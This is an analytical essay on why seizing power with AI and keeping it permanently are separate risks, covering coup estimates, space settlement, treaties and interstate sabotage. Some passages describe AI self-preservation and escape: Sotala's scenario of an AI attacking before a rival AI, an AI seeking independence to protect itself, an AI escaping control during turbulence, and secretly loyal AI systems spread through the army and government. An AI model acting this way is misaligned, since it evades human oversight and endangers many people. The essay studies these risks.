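In his essay for Forethought, William MacAskill describes several ways an order could become permanent without anyone seizing power. One depends on defence. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, but he thinks the settlement of space could favour defenders indefinitely. If nobody can capture a star system from its owner, whoever gets it first can keep it. Star systems would go to the groups that were strongest when the first spacecraft left if they were allocated first come, first served, or to the richest if they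 were auctioned.

This division could happen soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it. A government that won star systems at auction would get its share without conquering anyone, and might still hold the same share a billion years later. This depends on star systems being much easier to defend than to attack, which nobody can check yet. Owners might also sell or give away their systems, though MacAskill expects the original division to strongly influence the final one.

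AGI-enforced treaties are another route, and MacAskill thinks both sides might want such a treaty to avoid the damage of war and economic conflict. He notes that the treaties they want need not last indefinitely. But a treaty with no end date, signed by two elected governments, could outlast both governments and bind people who never voted for either.

Bostrom's singleton can also form without conquest, if cultures drift towards the same values. It would be permanent only if those values then stopped changing, and MacAskill gives a reason they might. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mostly because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If morality advances in the same way, parents who could choose their children's moral views might end that progress, even without a dictator.

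Even a protection against coups could make a political order permanent. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast interview by Gus Docker that The Cognitive Revolution republished, Tom Davidson hopes that people will program the AI systems running the economy, the government and the army to keep power balanced. He thinks a coup could then become impossible unless most people wanted one. The population could still vote to end its democracy, so this order would be less rigid than a dictator's. But it would use much the same technology as an AGI-enforced constitution, and the people who wrote the rules might shape politics for centuries. Anyone watching only for a seizure of power would overlook their decisions and those of whoever ran the auction of the stars.

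### The chance of permanent rule

Merging the two events also distorts forecasts. The chance that somebody seizes power and keeps it permanently is a product:

chance of permanent rule by seizure = chance of a seizure × chance that it lasts, given that it happens

Davidson has estimated something close to the first factor. In the interview with Docker that The Cognitive Revolution republished, he guessed the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the next thirty years at "10% or something". He put the risk from existing political trends, without AI, at around 2%. He said he was thinking about the United States, and he did not estimate how long the coup's leaders would stay in power. The episode's description repeats the 10% but leaves out the country.

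The table shows what the 10% implies for permanent rule under different assumptions about the chance of keeping power once it is seized. Nobody has measured that chance, so the values are only illustrations.

| Chance that a coup's order is permanent | Chance of a coup that leads to permanent rule |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 100% | 10% |

Someone who reads Davidson's figure for the chance of a power seizure as the chance of permanent dictatorship assumes that seized power is certain to last. If it had a 90% chance of lasting, this would be a small mistake, but if the chance were 1%, it would exaggerate the risk a hundredfold.

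Davidson's estimate covers one country, so the chance of permanent rule over the whole world depends on a further factor. If there is a 30% chance that the leaders of an American coup go on to dominate the world, and a 20% chance that their rule is then permanent, the chance of permanent world rule by this route is 10% × 30% × 20%, or 0.6%. Coups in other countries, and conquest by a state that never had a coup, would add to the total.

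Merging the factors can also hide an increase in risk. Suppose a coup without AI has a 1% chance of leading to permanent rule, while a coup with advanced AI has a 20% chance. With Davidson's figures, the chance of a coup rises fivefold, from 2% to 10%, but the chance of permanent rule rises a hundredfold, from 0.02% to 2%. Someone who tracked only the chance of a coup would greatly underestimate how much AI had raised the risk of permanent rule.

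The chance that seized power lasts also differs between kinds of coup. Davidson thinks that limited military AI, such as better drones, might be enough for a coup, but he asks why the existing army would not then take back control. Suppose that coups of this kind account for four points of his 10% chance of a coup, and coups with fully automated armies account for the other six. If 1% of the first kind and 20% of the second would last, the chance of permanent rule is 1.24%, nearly all of it from automated armies. A government that wanted to prevent coups would have to worry about both kinds, but one that cared mainly about permanent rule should concentrate on who commands the automated armies.

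The danger can be reduced by making coups less likely or by making the regimes they install less likely to last. By this calculation, halving either chance would reduce the chance of permanent rule by the same amount.

### Harm that needs no lasting control

An attacker could do enormous damage without gaining a DSA. The EA Forum entry on the term notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction. An attack that destroyed civilisation along with the attacker would leave nobody in control.

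Kaj Sotala (2019) argues in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that it may be unwise to focus only on an AI that gains a decisive strategic advantage. He proposes a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough technological and other advantages to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. An AI could have a major strategic advantage without taking control or keeping the advantage for any particular length of time.

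An AI could reach it without being superintelligent. Sotala's (2018) summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, lists biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as capabilities that might be enough. How skilled an AI would have to be at biological warfare depends on the strength of the world's defences. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who can launch a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war.

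Sotala argues that even a clever AI might attack before it was sure of winning, because waiting is risky if another AI is also preparing. Suppose an AI's attack would have a 20% chance of success today, 50% in a year and 90% in two years, but each year there is a 70% chance that its rival attacks first and leaves it unable to win. Waiting one year then gives it a 15% chance overall, and waiting two years gives it about 8%. Its best choice is to attack today, although the attack will probably fail. Such an attack might kill millions of people without coming close to world domination.

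Sotala suggests that an AI might want only enough independence to protect itself against more powerful AIs, without trying to take over. Someone who correctly judged that such an AI could not dominate the world could still be badly wrong to conclude that it was safe.

An attack that fails can also have permanent effects. Sotala thinks a catastrophe might contribute to "global turbulence", a period in which institutions are under strain and governments find it harder to cooperate or plan. A second AI that escaped control during this period might do far more damage than it otherwise would. Sotala does not estimate how likely these scenarios are, so his argument shows that disaster can happen without a decisive strategic advantage, but not how often it would.

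### The time after a seizure

Someone who assumes that a seizure of power is final has no reason to ask what people could do afterwards, but past coups show why the question matters. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century. Many of them removed rulers who had themselves taken power in a coup. Ghana had five successful coups between 1966 and 1981, and two of those overthrew officers who had come to power that way.

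AI might end this pattern, but not necessarily at the moment of the seizure. According to The Cognitive Revolution's transcript, Davidson told Docker that a "phase shift" comes when AI can fully replace the people in a government and an army. A president who seized power in 2031 with the help of drones but could not replace his soldiers until 2036 would depend for five years on people who might stop supporting him.

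During those years his opponents would have to act differently from people trying to prevent a coup. Davidson thinks a coup with limited AI would probably need some other source of legitimacy, such as a sitting president who presses the army not to intervene. Judges could deny him that legitimacy, officers could ignore the instruction, and officials could refuse to work. This resistance would be most useful early, since a government on the way to lock-in escape velocity becomes harder to remove every year.

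Some seizures of power are too gradual to have a clear end. Davidson describes Venezuela as a healthy democracy for forty years before Hugo Chávez came to power, and says the checks on the government then disappeared over ten or twenty years. An observer waiting for one decisive event might have concluded that no one had seized power yet, and later that it was too late to act, without noticing the years when the checks were disappearing.

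Who holds power in the interval matters too. Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be less bad than rule by one, because ten people bring more moral views and more room for compromise. They might also be more likely to quarrel, or to agree on an election that no single dictator would risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says the consequences of concentrated power depend on accountability, institutional constraints and whether people can contest decisions, all of which can vary after a seizure. An analysis that stops at the seizure can't distinguish a junta that has promised elections in two years from a dictator who is building a robot army.

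### Fear between states

The assumption that losing is final also affects what states do before anyone has won. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. They call the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state refrains from trying to dominate because it expects the others to disable its project.

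They describe a ladder of increasingly serious attacks:

- Spies read the messages of a rival's AI developers and locate its facilities.
- Saboteurs quietly corrupt its training runs or make its chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack its data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Missiles destroy those data centres or power plants.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

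In their view, burying the data centres would not solve the problem, because construction could take three to five times as long, which would give saboteurs more time to interfere.

How far up this ladder it makes sense to go depends partly on how long the rival would dominate. Suppose a state sees a 50% chance that its rival will come to dominate it, and could certainly prevent this with a war that would destroy 30% of the value of its future. As in the earlier example of two players racing to AGI, its people value each year 5% less than the year before, and they get nothing from life under domination. Permanent domination would destroy all of that value, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 50%, and war looks better. Ten years of domination followed by a full recovery would destroy about 40%, so the expected loss is 20%, which is less than the loss from war. With these numbers, war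 is the better choice only if domination would last more than about eighteen years.

This calculation leaves out some reasons to attack that do not depend on how long dominance lasts. Patell and Guest call an attack on a country's survival "trampling." If the winner broke up the losing country and killed its leaders, the end of the winner's dominance ten years later would not bring them back. A government that expected this would have as much to fear from temporary domination as from permanent domination. Hendrycks and colleagues also think states would sabotage a rival's project because the rival might lose control of its AI. That danger would remain even if nobody could dominate for long.

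History gives reason to be careful about treating a rival's advance as final. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes against the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union and China both got the bomb, and neither came to rule the United States. The comparison is imperfect because neither country had a monopoly, but it shows that a country can live with a rival's advance that looked intolerable beforehand.

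Experts disagree widely about whether fear of AI would lead to war. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of published estimates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report several doubts about a decisive advantage, including the possibility that espionage would make it short-lived. But they argue that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win.

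The same assumption encourages governments to race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls it the "Durable Lead Assumption", the belief that temporary advantages in speed turn into permanent strategic positions. A government that believes this can justify almost any risk for a few months' lead. Some models do not assume that a lead lasts. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable between 0, where winning brings no advantage, and 1, where the winner takes everything. A short-lived advantage could have a value in between, and the model's users can see how much their conclusions depend on that value.

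Treating gaining and keeping power as one event also makes it look harder to reassure rivals than it is. If rivals expect an American DSA to be temporary, as Patell and Guest think they might, a promise of restraint has to hold only until the situation changes. Long promises are hard to believe because, as Patell and Guest point out, new leaders may not share the intentions of those who made the promise, and leaders may themselves change as domination comes within reach. A five-year promise has to survive only one or two presidential elections rather than every future one.

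One of their more speculative proposals is an escrow. The United States would hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the country had not attacked its rivals. If the assets were due back some years after American AI reached an agreed level, rivals would have a limited period of relative safety. They could use it to negotiate a new international order or to develop their own AI. The United States could still wait until it got the assets back and attack the next day, so the arrangement helps only if rivals have become stronger by then. The assets might also look trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer.

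Patell and Guest consider a way around the repayment problem. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after an attack. The United States would never need to take them home, so the deposit would have no end date.

A state that expects permanent domination would want a guarantee covering every future American AI system, not just a few years of safety. According to Patell and Guest, each system would then have to refuse to help build any successor that lacked the same guarantee. They think this would be extremely hard and warn that the same technology could lock in malicious principles. An attempt to rule out permanent domination completely could therefore give someone the means to achieve it.

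### When the simplification costs little

There is a reasonable case for treating gaining and keeping power as one event. If whoever seized power could make it permanent within days, opponents would have no time to act in between. To prevent permanent rule, they would have to prevent the seizure, and they could ignore what came after.

With AI, it is more plausible to treat gaining and keeping power as one event than it was for past coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses concentrated power and lock-in separately, but notes that the same developments sometimes make both possible. Secret loyalty, which Davidson also described to 80,000 Hours, is an example. If the head of an AI company has spread this loyalty to himself from his research AIs to the AIs used by the army and the government, the systems that would keep him in power are in place before he seizes it.

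Events might also move faster than institutions can respond. Davidson told Docker, in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution republished, that the risk of AI-enabled coups will probably emerge and be resolved within four years, with no election in between. His estimate covers whether a coup happens, not how long its leaders would then last. In his five-year scenario, companies automate AI research in three years, a few people control superintelligence after four, and robot soldiers or political capture follow a year later. The scenario ends with the seizure, so it is not evidence that the interval afterward would be short.

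For the interval to be too short to matter, several things would have to be true at the time of the seizure:

- The ruler's machines can already do the work of the soldiers and officials who might turn on him.
- The machines have the goals he intended, and will keep them.
- No foreign state can intervene, either because he has disarmed them all or because his defences are too strong.
- He wants to rule indefinitely and acts on it before anyone can organise against him.

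If each of the four conditions had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would be true about 41% of the time, and treating every seizure as permanent would overstate the risk by a factor of about two and a half. At 95% each, all four would be true about 81% of the time, and the error would be small enough to ignore for many purposes. A military coup next year with today's drones would not meet the first condition, nor would a president who dismantled a democracy over fifteen years.

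Even if all four conditions held, the simplification would work only for the top row of the table. Two countries could still sign a treaty that bound their descendants forever, and an AI with no chance of ruling could still kill ten million people. But if a rival really could make its power permanent within days of seizing it, a government that feared losing as final would be right about how long the loss would last.
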